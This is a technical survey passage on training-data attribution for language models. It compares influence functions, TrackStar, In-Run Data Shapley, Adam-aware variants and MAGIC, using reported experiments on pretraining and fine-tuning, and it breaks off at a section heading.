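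LESS therefore differs from first-order in-run values in several ways. For example, its cosine similarity ignores the length of a gradient, which may be useful for spotting a mislabelled image. The weighting matters even more in the CIFAR-10 test. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used checkpoints from epochs 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and cut the learning rate to a tenth every ten epochs. If they kept the usual weighting by learning rate, the checkpoint at epoch 10 had 90 percent of the total weight, and LESS was close to using a single checkpoint. Its score of 0.55 therefore can't show whether using more checkpoints helps. In the original fine-tuning experiments, *LESS* (2024) reports that selection was less effective with fewer checkpoints, though still better than random.

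The rise in TRAK's AUROC from 0.511 to 0.617 looks like better evidence because only the number of checkpoints changed, but averaging over 25 checkpoints also averages over 25 random projections. TRAK uses these projections to compress gradients, and its standard procedure draws a new one for each model. Park and colleagues designed TRAK to average over several independently trained models, which smooths out differences between seeds, and they suggest checkpoints from a single run as a substitute that takes less compute.

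The projections may account for most of the gain in this experiment. The checkpoints were the last 25 of the run. If Wang, Mittal and colleagues saved one per epoch, the learning rate over that period was at most 0.00001, a hundredth of its starting value, and it fell to 0.0000001 by the end. The network can hardly have changed between the later checkpoints, so averaging over them added little information. Computing TRAK from one checkpoint with 25 different projections would test this.

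### Changing one thing at a time

On the Pile, the in-run method and the influence function differed in their layers, their use of curvature and their checkpoints. A controlled comparison would keep the training run, the candidate texts and the validation texts the same, and move from one method to the other in single steps:

| Score | Checkpoint | Layers | Inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order in-run value | Step that used the text | All | No |
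| Last-layer in-run value | Step that used the text | Last | No |
| Last-layer dot product | Final | Last | No |
| Influence function, as on the Pile | Final | Last | Yes |

The difference between neighbouring rows would show the effect of one change. The inverse Hessian may matter more in some layers than in others, so the comparison should also include two final-checkpoint scores computed from all the layers, one with the inverse Hessian and one without. If the score without it, a plain dot product, did as well as the in-run values, the use of the final checkpoint couldn't explain the influence function's results.

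The learning rate and the damping could still bias such a test. In-run values are scaled by the learning rate, which was low during the first 2,000 steps, so researchers should divide it out before ranking texts from different steps. They should also choose the damping on separate validation texts, since a poor choice would make the inverse Hessian look worse than it is.

Even then, the table compares one checkpoint with another. To test whether using many checkpoints helps, researchers would need to score every text at, say, ten saved checkpoints and average the results. If the average did better than the scores from both the final checkpoint and the step that used the text, that would support Wang, Mittal and colleagues' argument. For single-epoch training, though, it would favour a method like TracIn-CP over In-Run Data Shapley.

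Most of this would take little extra computation. The ghost dot-product already calculates a separate term for each layer before adding them up, so the second row would only require saving the last layers' terms. The dot products at the final checkpoint would need one more pass through the 320,000 texts, which takes no more computation than the 20,000-step run.

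## What do other attribution studies of pretraining corpora show?

The influence function tested on the Pile used only the final checkpoint and probably only the last layers, so we can't tell which of these limits caused its weak results. Other studies have scored pretraining data using a final checkpoint and nearly all of a model's layers, and a few have measured how the effect of a text changes during training.

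### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues introduced TrackStar, a method that looks for the training texts that influenced a model's answer. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for two epochs on C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then ranked every passage for each of 5,415 factual prompts, such as one asking which country Carleton College is in.

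TrackStar takes all its gradients from the final checkpoint and covers every layer except the token embeddings. For a text $z$ with the gradient $g_z$, it computes

$$u(z) = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{g_z}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z, v) = \frac{u(z)}{\lVert u(z) \rVert} \cdot \frac{u(v)}{\lVert u(v) \rVert}$$

where $v$ is the prompt with its correct answer. The formula has four parts:

1. **Optimizer correction.** During training, the Adafactor optimizer keeps an estimate $V$ of each parameter's average squared gradient. TrackStar divides each gradient entry by the square root of that estimate. If one parameter's gradient is usually about 10 and another's about 0.1, entries of 10 and 0.1 both become 1.
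2. **Projection.** The random matrix $P$ compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. For all of C4, the saved vectors take up 87 terabytes.
3. **Hessian approximation.** The matrix $R$ records the directions in which compressed gradients are often large, and $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks them. Chang and colleagues mix a matrix from the training texts with one from the prompts, so that wording shared by all the prompts counts for less.
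4. **Normalisation.** TrackStar scales every vector to length 1, which makes the score a cosine similarity.

TrackStar's optimizer correction also roughly corrects for curvature. It divides both gradients by $\sqrt{V}$, so each parameter's contribution to their dot product is divided by $V$. TrackStar is therefore close to an influence function with normalised gradients.

Normalisation stops texts from ranking highly just because their gradients are large. Suppose the prompt's vector is $(1, 0)$. A long, rambling page with the vector $(6, 8)$ has a dot product of 6 with the prompt's vector, while a short relevant text with $(2, 0)$ has a dot product of 2. Their cosine similarities are 0.6 and 1, which puts the relevant text first.

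### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

Chang and colleagues tested whether TrackStar finds texts that state the fact, and separately whether it finds texts that change the model's prediction.

For the retrieval test, they used the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A prompt scores 1 if the top-ranked text states the fact, 1/2 if the first text to state it is ranked second, and so on. For the other test, which they call tail-patching, they trained the final model for one more step on a single retrieved text and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten texts for each prompt.

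They began with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences from T-REx, a dataset that marks which sentences state which facts:

| Method | MRR | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.620 | 0.31 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| Normalised gradients with a Hessian approximation | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| Normalised gradients | 0.266 | 0.65 |
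| Plain gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.35 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Sentences marked as stating the fact | | 0.52 |

They then searched all of C4, using another language model to judge whether a passage stated the fact:

| Method | MRR | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Normalised gradients with optimizer correction | 0.252 | 1.95 |
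| Gradient dot product with optimizer correction | 0.003 | 0.04 |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact, but TrackStar was much better at finding texts that change the model's prediction. Even sentences known to state the fact raised the probability less than the texts TrackStar retrieved.

One reason is that a sentence stating a fact has little effect on a model that already answers correctly. Such a sentence raised the probability by 0.32 points when the model already answered correctly, compared with 1.10 points when it answered wrongly. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it ranks the sentence equally high in both cases.

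A text can also make an answer more likely without stating it. TrackStar's top passage for "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney" explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. It doesn't mention Disneyland, but it may strengthen the pattern of places being named after people. For a question about where an Ethiopian named Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage described a different Alemayehu. Some results were noise, such as a gaming podcast for a question about Cadillac.

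The tail-patch test trains the final model only a little further, though, so it favours gradient methods, as the early steps of Wei and colleagues' test did. Tail-patching also doesn't show what a passage contributed when the model first trained on it, or how the model would have turned out without it.

The two bottom rows of the C4 table are the most useful comparison for the question about noise. They use the same checkpoint, layers and optimizer correction, but normalisation raises the MRR from 0.003 to 0.252. A few large gradients can therefore make a ranking from the final model look almost useless, even though the gradients' directions contain a lot of information. With all its corrections, TrackStar placed a passage stating the fact among its top ten, out of 365 million, for 51.5 percent of the prompts. In-run values are also unnormalised dot products, so they could have the same problem.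 The chunks of the Pile all had 1,024 tokens, so differences in length can't be the cause there, but large gradients could have other causes.

TRAK's results show that small tests can overstate how well a method works. It reached an MRR of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 distractors per fact, as earlier studies had done, but it did much worse on the full set. They attribute the poor result mainly to a correction that TRAK applies to whole texts instead of tokens, and to its lack of normalisation.

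### What a well-learned fact leaves behind

TrackStar found fewer passages stating the fact for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 mentions in C4. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these early, so their gradients had become small by the final checkpoint. (Some of the prompts were also meaningless, such as one asking for the country of "City".)

Normalisation can't fully fix this. Suppose a passage's gradient is the sum of two parts at right angles, one from the sentence with the fact and the other from the rest of the passage. If both have length 1 and the prompt's gradient points along the first part, the cosine similarity is 0.71. Once the model knows the fact, the first part may shrink to 0.1 while the second stays at 1, and the similarity falls to 0.10. An in-run value from the step where the model first learned the fact would avoid this problem, but one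 from a later repetition would not.

Nevertheless, Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's overall MRR rose as pretraining continued and was higher for larger models. They take this as a sign that better models rely more on texts that state the facts. At least for facts, the final checkpoint seems to be a better place to compute gradients than an early one.

### Retraining without the facts

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked more directly whether high-scoring texts are the ones a model learned from. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. If the retrained model lacked that knowledge, they tested whether attribution methods identified the removed sentences.

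One study removed every sentence that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, from a model's Wikipedia training data, along with many sentences that mentioned only one, and then retrained the model. The original model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus right. The retrained model lost 261 of those and kept about 60 percent. A model can evidently get many facts right without the texts that state them, perhaps by guessing from what it knows about each entity.

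The retrained model also gained about 160 facts. Sindlinger and colleagues think removing an entity such as Warsaw made the model less likely to confuse it with the correct answer to questions about other capitals. But they trained each model with only one seed and shuffled the two datasets independently, so some gains and losses may be due to chance. A fact lost by chance would make an attribution method look worse than it is, because the removed sentences would not have caused the loss.

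They tested normalised gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. To isolate the fact, they subtracted each text's score for a wrong answer from its score for the right one. At most 26 percent of the top ten texts mentioned both entities on Wikipedia, and at most 35 percent did on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten mentioned only one of the two.

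Up to 86 percent of the top texts contained the right grammatical construction for sentences like "there are few cars", compared with 30 percent for reflexives like "the boy hurt himself". Many of the remaining texts still looked relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" should match "boy".

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity without a curvature correction was consistently the weakest. Chang and colleagues also found that applying their Hessian approximation to normalised gradients improved results on both tests. This goes against the idea that curvature corrections mainly add noise, although the compression and damping in these methods may have removed the worst of that noise.

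Scoring whole documents can also hide which passages matter. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a small Pythia model. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. They then found toxic passages by scoring individual tokens, correcting for what toxic and non-toxic prompts had in common. Discouraging the model from learning these passages reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

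### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare factual questions with simple mathematics. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

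| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method of solution in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Ruis and colleagues found that a document that influenced one slope question usually influenced other slope questions with different numbers. Shared wording is unlikely to explain this correlation, because it was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. Influence scores for different factual questions were also mostly uncorrelated. They conclude that the models learned a procedure from many documents instead of retrieving answers to particular problems.

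Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. To compare answers of different lengths, Ruis and colleagues divided each influence score by the answer's information content, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The influence of the top documents also varied more from question to question for factual questions. This makes sense if only a few documents contain an obscure fact, because a random sample may miss them all.

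The low influence of each document on reasoning has two possible explanations. If thousands of documents teach subtraction, the model may never have depended much on any one of them. Or some early documents may have taught it a great deal before later ones made them redundant. An influence function computed at the final checkpoint would give both kinds of document low scores, but in-run values could distinguish them if the researchers had chosen the questions before training.

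The scores also leave out the attention layers, and the sample might have missed rare documents that mattered for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues consider such a miss unlikely because the sample contained answers to many of the arithmetic steps, but these did not rank highly. They did not retrain the Command R models to check the rankings. In a separate fine-tuning test with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing documents with high influence scores lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

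### Moving towards the final parameters

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, followed the whole run without choosing any validation text. They measured how far each update moved the model towards its final parameters. The contribution of a batch is the fall in squared distance:

$$C(B_t) = \lVert w_T - w_t \rVert^2 - \lVert w_T - w_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

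If text $z$ moves the parameters by $d_z = -\eta_t g_z$, its share is

$$C(z) = 2\, d_z \cdot (w_T - w_t) - d_z \cdot \sum_{y \in B_t} d_y$$

Suppose a single parameter is at 0 and will end at 1, and two texts in a batch move it by 0.2 and 0.1. Its squared distance from the final value falls from 1 to 0.49. The texts' shares of that drop are 0.34 and 0.17, which add up to the full 0.51.

Nishida and colleagues relate their measure to TracIn. It is also an exact In-Run Data Shapley value when the squared distance replaces the validation loss. Because that distance is quadratic, the second-order in-run formula gives the same shares without approximation error.

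They applied it to 18 training runs from Pythia and PolyPythias, a set of repeated Pythia runs with different seeds. Each run had 154 saved checkpoints, and they treated each text as if the model had trained on it at the last checkpoint saved before its actual training step. They checked this shortcut by rerunning parts of the smallest model's training. The Spearman correlation between the shortcut's values and the exact values was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

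In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Almost no texts moved the model away from its final parameters before step 70,000, but 8 to 10 percent did near the end. Science and computing texts were common among the lowest contributors in the first half of training and became more common among the highest contributors later. Literary texts showed the opposite pattern.

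The main domain patterns were similar across seeds, except in one run where training had failed. They were less consistent across model sizes. In the two smallest models, science and technology texts became more common among the lowest contributors towards the end of training. The highest contributors showed no trend common to all six sizes.

Choosing another endpoint changed the scores a lot:

| Endpoint | Average correlation with scores for the final endpoint |
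|---|---|
| Step 30,000 | −0.55 |
| Step 70,000 | −0.17 |
| Step 120,000 | 0.57 |
| Step 140,000 | 1.00 |

The negative correlations are less surprising because Nishida and colleagues averaged over five stretches of training, starting at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000. Four of these come after step 30,000, when the model was already moving away from that endpoint. The table therefore doesn't show how well different endpoints would agree about texts the model trained on before reaching any of them.

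A text can also move the parameters towards their final values without improving the model's predictions. When Nishida and colleagues scored the same texts with TracIn for particular validation domains, the results depended on the domain, and the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. So measuring movement towards the final parameters shows that different texts contribute to it at different times, but not which ones improved the model.

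### Influence that changes sign

A text can even help with another text at one stage of training and interfere with it later. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied this with a Bayesian influence function. At each checkpoint, they sampled many models with similar parameters and measured their losses on two texts. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, training on one text should help with the other. In the sign convention used here, the influence is

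$$\text{Cov}\big(\ell(w, z),\, \ell(w, v)\big)$$

This needs no inverse Hessian, and researchers can use it before training has converged.

Lee and colleagues predicted that influence could peak when a model moves from one way of solving a problem to another. Suppose the new solution lowers the loss on one text from 2 to 1 and on another from 3 to 1. If half the sampled models use the new solution, the difference between the two groups adds $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.5$ to the covariance of the two losses. If only a tenth use it, the difference adds $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.18$.

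The first test of this used a small linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network learned to separate animals from plants before it separated mammals from birds. Training on the dog example helped with the sparrow early on, because both are animals, but hurt once the network had to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog and tracking the losses gave a similar curve of influence over training. Leaving an example out for only a short period had the largest effect when its measured influence peaked.

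Very early in training, learning from opening brackets and similar markers helped Pythia models predict closing ones, and vice versa, but this influence soon turned negative as the models learned to tell them apart. The influence of repeated word patterns on each other began to rise around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell, which matches earlier findings about when Pythia learns to continue such patterns.

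Lee and colleagues warn that adding up scores across checkpoints can hide these changes. If a text's influence is 0.3 at one checkpoint and −0.3 at another, the two cancel in a TracIn-CP score with equal learning rates. In single-epoch training, a text's in-run value has only one term, so nothing can cancel within it, but the values of different texts can still cancel in a domain's total.

Matlin and colleagues argue that the training path contains information that is missing from the final checkpoint. These experiments support that claim for the timing of an effect, since gradients at the end of training can't show that the dog once helped with the sparrow. The last point of the leave-one-out curve is enough to show how the finished model depends on the dog, without the earlier changes of sign. The earlier history matters most for explaining how the model learned, or for deciding when to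 show it a text.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that its Bayesian method and EK-FAC both did poorly at finding relevant texts among 400 candidates in a test on a larger model, Pythia-2.8B. Repeating EK-FAC with the same settings sometimes gave different results, probably because its curvature estimate depends on answers sampled from the model. More samples should reduce this noise.

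### The missing comparison

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run In-Run Data Shapley and an all-layer influence function on the same pretraining corpus. The closest comparison is an experiment in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper that introduces a software library for attribution. The experiment compares EK-FAC and TrackStar with three methods that follow the training run: SOURCE, AdamW-influence and MAGIC, another form of unrolled differentiation. It does not include In-Run Data Shapley.

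One study continued the pretraining of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B on 512 short sequences from WikiText-2, then repeated the run without each of 50 sequences in turn. On GPT-2, the average Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.845 for AdamW-influence and 0.833 for MAGIC. These correlations are high, but the test measured the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which both methods try to estimate. The run also lasted only 16 steps, with 32 sequences per batch, so later training had little time to erase a sequence's effect.

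## Do scores that follow training predict what retraining does?

Pretraining takes thousands of steps and nearly always uses Adam or AdamW, but In-Run Data Shapley's formulas assume plain gradient descent. The optimizer and the length of the run both affect how well a score that follows training predicts the effect of removing a text and retraining.

### What Adam does to a gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. At step $t$, each average moves part of the way towards its latest value, which comes from the batch's gradient $g_t$:

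$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1})$$

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

Adam then moves the parameters:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

The average gradient $m_t$ gives the update momentum, because past gradients keep moving the parameters for a while. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives smaller steps to parameters whose gradients are usually large, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up during the first steps. AdamW also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

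Under plain gradient descent, each text in a batch moves the parameters by its own amount, and these moves add up. Adam breaks this additivity because a text's gradient also changes the divisor. Take one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1, and two texts with gradients of 3 and 1. At the very first step, the parameter moves as follows:

| Texts in the batch | Gradient | Move, plain gradient descent | Move, Adam |
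|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Either text alone causes the whole Adam move, and adding the other doesn't change it. A Shapley value would split the move equally between them, although A's gradient is three times as large as B's.

This effect soon fades. With a typical $\beta_2$ of 0.999, a single step's squared gradient gets a weight of only 0.1 percent in the running average. If that average was 1 before the step, the divisor is 1.004 with A alone and 1.007 with both texts, so the moves from each text alone again add up to very nearly the move from both.

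Two other differences last for the whole run. Adam gives each parameter its own step size, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose the validation gradient is $(1, 1)$, text P has the gradient $(5, 0)$ and text Q has $(0, 0.5)$. P has the higher plain dot product, 5 to 0.5. If gradients for the two parameters are usually around 10 and 0.1, dividing by those sizes puts Q ahead, 5 to 0.5. Momentum spreads a text's effect over time. With a $\beta_1$ of 0.9, only a tenth of the effect occurs at the step that used the text, and about a third remains after ten steps. An in-run value includes only the step that used the text.

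### In-Run Data Shapley for Adam

Ding and colleagues adapted the method by changing the utility. To value a subset of a batch, they start from Adam's actual running averages before the step, apply an update with only the texts in that subset, and measure the change in validation loss. Every subset is therefore valued from the same training history.

They then make two approximations. They use only the slope of the validation loss, as the first-order version does, and they take the divisor from the previous step, so the current texts no longer affect it. With positive values for helpful texts, the part of the score that depends on text $z$ is

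$$\eta_t\, c_t \sum_i \frac{g_{v,i}\; g_{z,i}}{\sqrt{v_{t-1,i}} + \varepsilon}$$

The sum runs over the parameters, and $c_t$ is the fraction of a gradient's contribution to the updates that is applied at the step where the gradient is computed. Apart from $c_t$, this is the first-order in-run value with a separate learning rate for each parameter, so it still works with the ghost dot-product.

Their published formula also adds the effect of past momentum to every text's score. That term is the same for every text in a batch, so it doesn't change their ranking. But it doesn't belong in a Shapley value, because momentum moves the parameters whether or not the text is in the batch, so its effect cancels out of the text's marginal contribution.

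Ding and colleagues checked the scores by applying single Adam updates and measuring the actual changes in loss. Scores from the Adam version, before the ghost approximation, had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with these changes, compared with 0.84 for the original formula (0.74 in the paper's introduction). The Adam version's correlation stayed above 0.96 at learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.001. The ghost approximation agreed with the full Adam formula at 0.98 overall and at 0.75 during the first ten steps, when each new gradient changes the divisor most.

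These results show that the formula measures a text's effect on one update, but not that its values predict the outcome of retraining.

The paper prominently presents a much lower figure, 0.11, as evidence against using the original formula on Adam-trained models. According to the description of the experiment, this figure compares scores from two separate runs, one with Adam and one with plain gradient descent. Retraining-based Data Shapley values from the two optimizers also barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.06. The optimizer may well change which texts matter, but seed noise could cause much of the disagreement. Comparing two Adam runs with each other would show how much seed noise contributes.

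Ding and colleagues did retrain in one experiment. They scored 5,000 film-review sentences while fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, then removed some and trained again. The table gives accuracy on 872 validation sentences, averaged over three seeds.

| Share removed | Adam, lowest values | Adam, random | Plain descent, lowest values | Plain descent, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.839 | 0.813 |
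| 20% | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.823 | 0.771 |
| 30% | 0.868 | 0.860 | 0.712 | 0.676 |

Removing low-valued sentences beat random removal every time, so the values carried some information over to new runs. The accuracies on the right are lower because the models there were worse overall. Random removal also did badly there, and low-value removal beat it by a wider margin than under Adam. Ding and colleagues instead take the lower accuracies as a sign that scores based on plain gradient descent are less reliable. Testing the original formula's scores on an Adam-trained model would have shown directly whether they are.

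The results of Ding and colleagues' source-finding test are harder to explain. They trained DistilGPT-2 on Wikipedia text and looked for the source of a rewritten sentence among about 1,000 training texts. When the query was a shortened copy of the source, the source's average rank was 3.4 with the Adam version and 166 with the original formula. But the optimizer mismatch alone can't explain the rank of 166, because Wang, Mittal and colleagues also used the original formula on a model trained with AdamW in their paraphrase test on the Pile, and it ranked the source first among 320,000 texts. The two tests also disagree about the influence function, which ranked the source higher than the original in-run formula did in three of Ding and colleagues' four conditions but lower on the Pile.

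### Following a missing text through AdamW

Predicting the final model takes more than correcting one update, because a missing text also changes the later ones. Deng and colleagues studied how well unrolled formulas estimate the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, and divided the errors by cause:

- **Configuration:** the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used, for example plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.
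- **Algorithm:** the formula uses approximations, mainly the assumption that gradients change in proportion to the change in parameters.
- **System:** rounding and the order of operations on a graphics processor vary slightly, which affects retraining as well.

Their correction for the optimizer, AdamW-influence, tracks three gaps between the actual run and a run without the text: one in the parameters and one in each running average. Write these gaps as $\delta w$, $\delta m$ and $\delta v$. At the step where the text is missing, the gradient changes by $-g_z$. At each later step, leaving out Adam's scaling of early averages, the gaps change as follows:

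1. The gap in the parameters changes the batch's gradient by $\delta g = H_t\, \delta w_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss.
2. The gap in the average gradient becomes $\delta m_t = \beta_1\, \delta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, \delta g$.
3. The gap in the average squared gradient becomes $\delta v_t = \beta_2\, \delta v_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\, g_t\, \delta g$.
4. The parameters move by a different amount, because both the numerator and the divisor of the update have changed:

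$$\delta w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\delta w_t - \eta_t\left(\frac{\delta m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon} - \frac{m_t\,\delta v_t}{2\sqrt{v_t}\,(\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon)^2}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of AdamW's shrinkage. If the formula tracked only $\delta w$, it would miss the part of the text's effect that is stored in the momentum and has not yet reached the weights.

The calculation takes about three times as much working memory and computation as the version for plain gradient descent. It also can't use the usual compression by random projection, because that mixes parameters together and AdamW scales each one separately. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the parameters. For the language models, they repeat the calculation with ten subsets and average the scores.

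They trained every model with AdamW and compared the scores of 200 training examples for each image model, and 50 for each language model, with the results of reruns. The table gives Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Formula for plain descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
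| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every case, but the correlation was still only 0.276 for Llama at the higher rate and 0.090 for a small image network. None of these runs lasted more than about 100 steps.

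### Why the error builds up

Once the optimizer matched, nearly all of the remaining error in the MNIST network came from the estimated change in the parameters. The unrolled formula assumes that the loss's curvature stays the same across the gap between the two runs, which isn't always true.

Suppose the actual run sits at $w = 0$, where the training gradient is zero, and removing a text has shifted the other run to $w = 0.4$. The gradient at $w$ is $w + w^2/2$, but the formula keeps only the first term. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, the gap shrinks as follows:

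| Later steps | Actual gap | Estimated gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.360 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.311 | 0.324 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.292 | 0.017 |

Every step adds a new error to what remains of the old ones. Doubling the learning rate would raise the first error from 0.008 to 0.016. A higher rate also makes the initial gap larger, because the missing text would have moved the parameters further. The neglected term grows with the square of that gap.

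In the MNIST experiments, too, scores were more accurate at lower learning rates and for examples used near the end of training. AdamW-influence ranked examples from the last few batches almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89, so a developer could use the estimates to find the scores likely to be least accurate.

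Learning rate and run length are both unfavourable in pretraining. The GPT-2 run on the Pile had a peak learning rate of 0.0006, 60 times the rate at which AdamW-influence reached 0.842, and the run used for the filtering test lasted 20,000 steps.

### How far ahead should data selection look?

A developer choosing data during training doesn't have to predict the final model. At each step, Deng and colleagues draw a batch of candidate examples, estimate how each would affect the validation loss $K$ steps later, and train on those expected to lower it most. Increasing $K$ captures later effects but accumulates more error in the estimates.

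The MNIST experiments compared estimates that look 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps ahead. The best choice was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. At lower learning rates, the estimate can look further ahead before its errors outweigh the extra information.

They also compared this with scoring the data over a complete run and then training a new model on the selected examples. Selection during training, looking 2 to 10 steps ahead, did as well or better in all four settings. Deng and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate over a full run. But the scores from a complete run are also used for a new run, whose parameters differ at every step, and this could hurt selection even if the scores were exact.

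The first-order in-run value corresponds to $K = 0$, since it measures only the immediate change in loss. It avoids the accumulated error because it leaves out later effects. The sweep started at $K = 2$, so it can't show how much worse selection is with no look-ahead.

### MAGIC: the exact derivative

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes most of the approximations. It gives every training text a weight of 1, then differentiates through the whole training run to compute exactly how a tiny change in that weight would affect the final validation loss.

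The calculation goes backwards through training one update at a time, as Hara and colleagues' does for plain gradient descent, but it differentiates the update of the optimizer used in training. With Adam, it therefore carries back gradients for the running averages as well as the parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom call the result the exact influence function. Unlike Koh and Liang's influence function, it needs the training run as well as the final model.

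MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but it only estimates what happens when a text is removed, by extending the slope in a straight line from a weight of 1 to a weight of 0. This works only if training is smooth, meaning that small changes in the texts' weights cause only small changes in the slope. Adam can make training less smooth because the slope of $\sqrt{v}$ is very large when $v$ is close to zero. At $v = 10^{-12}$ the slope is 500,000, and adding a constant of $10^{-6}$ under the root reduces it to about 500.

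The software saves only a few states at a time and recomputes the rest. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced this algorithm, notes that it takes considerably more computation than training the model once. Ilyas and Engstrom put the computation at three to five training runs for each validation text.

The test of MAGIC keeps the initial parameters and data order fixed, so only the training data changes. With a random 1 percent of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier trained from scratch and 0.97 for instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a Google language model. EK-FAC and TRAK stayed below 0.4. MAGIC's score fell when up to 20 percent of the data was removed, because its linear prediction had to extrapolate further.

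The comparison puts EK-FAC and TRAK at some disadvantage. EK-FAC uses one finished model and TRAK averages over several, but neither follows the data order of the particular run being tested, so they could predict the average over many runs better than they predict this one. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over seeds would also predict that average, with correspondingly more computation.

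Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test in two settings. MAGIC's LDS was 0.995 for a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned for 256 steps. For an image classifier trained from scratch for 2,000 steps, it was 0.909 with 1 percent of the data removed and 0.778 with 5 percent, so the method can work on long runs.

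Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed to score many validation texts. A single backward pass can score any weighted combination of them, so they chose informative combinations and estimated the individual scores from the results. On the language model, using 100 passes for 500 validation texts gave an LDS of 0.545. Near-perfect accuracy for each text still required all 500 passes.

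### A full pretraining run and short windows

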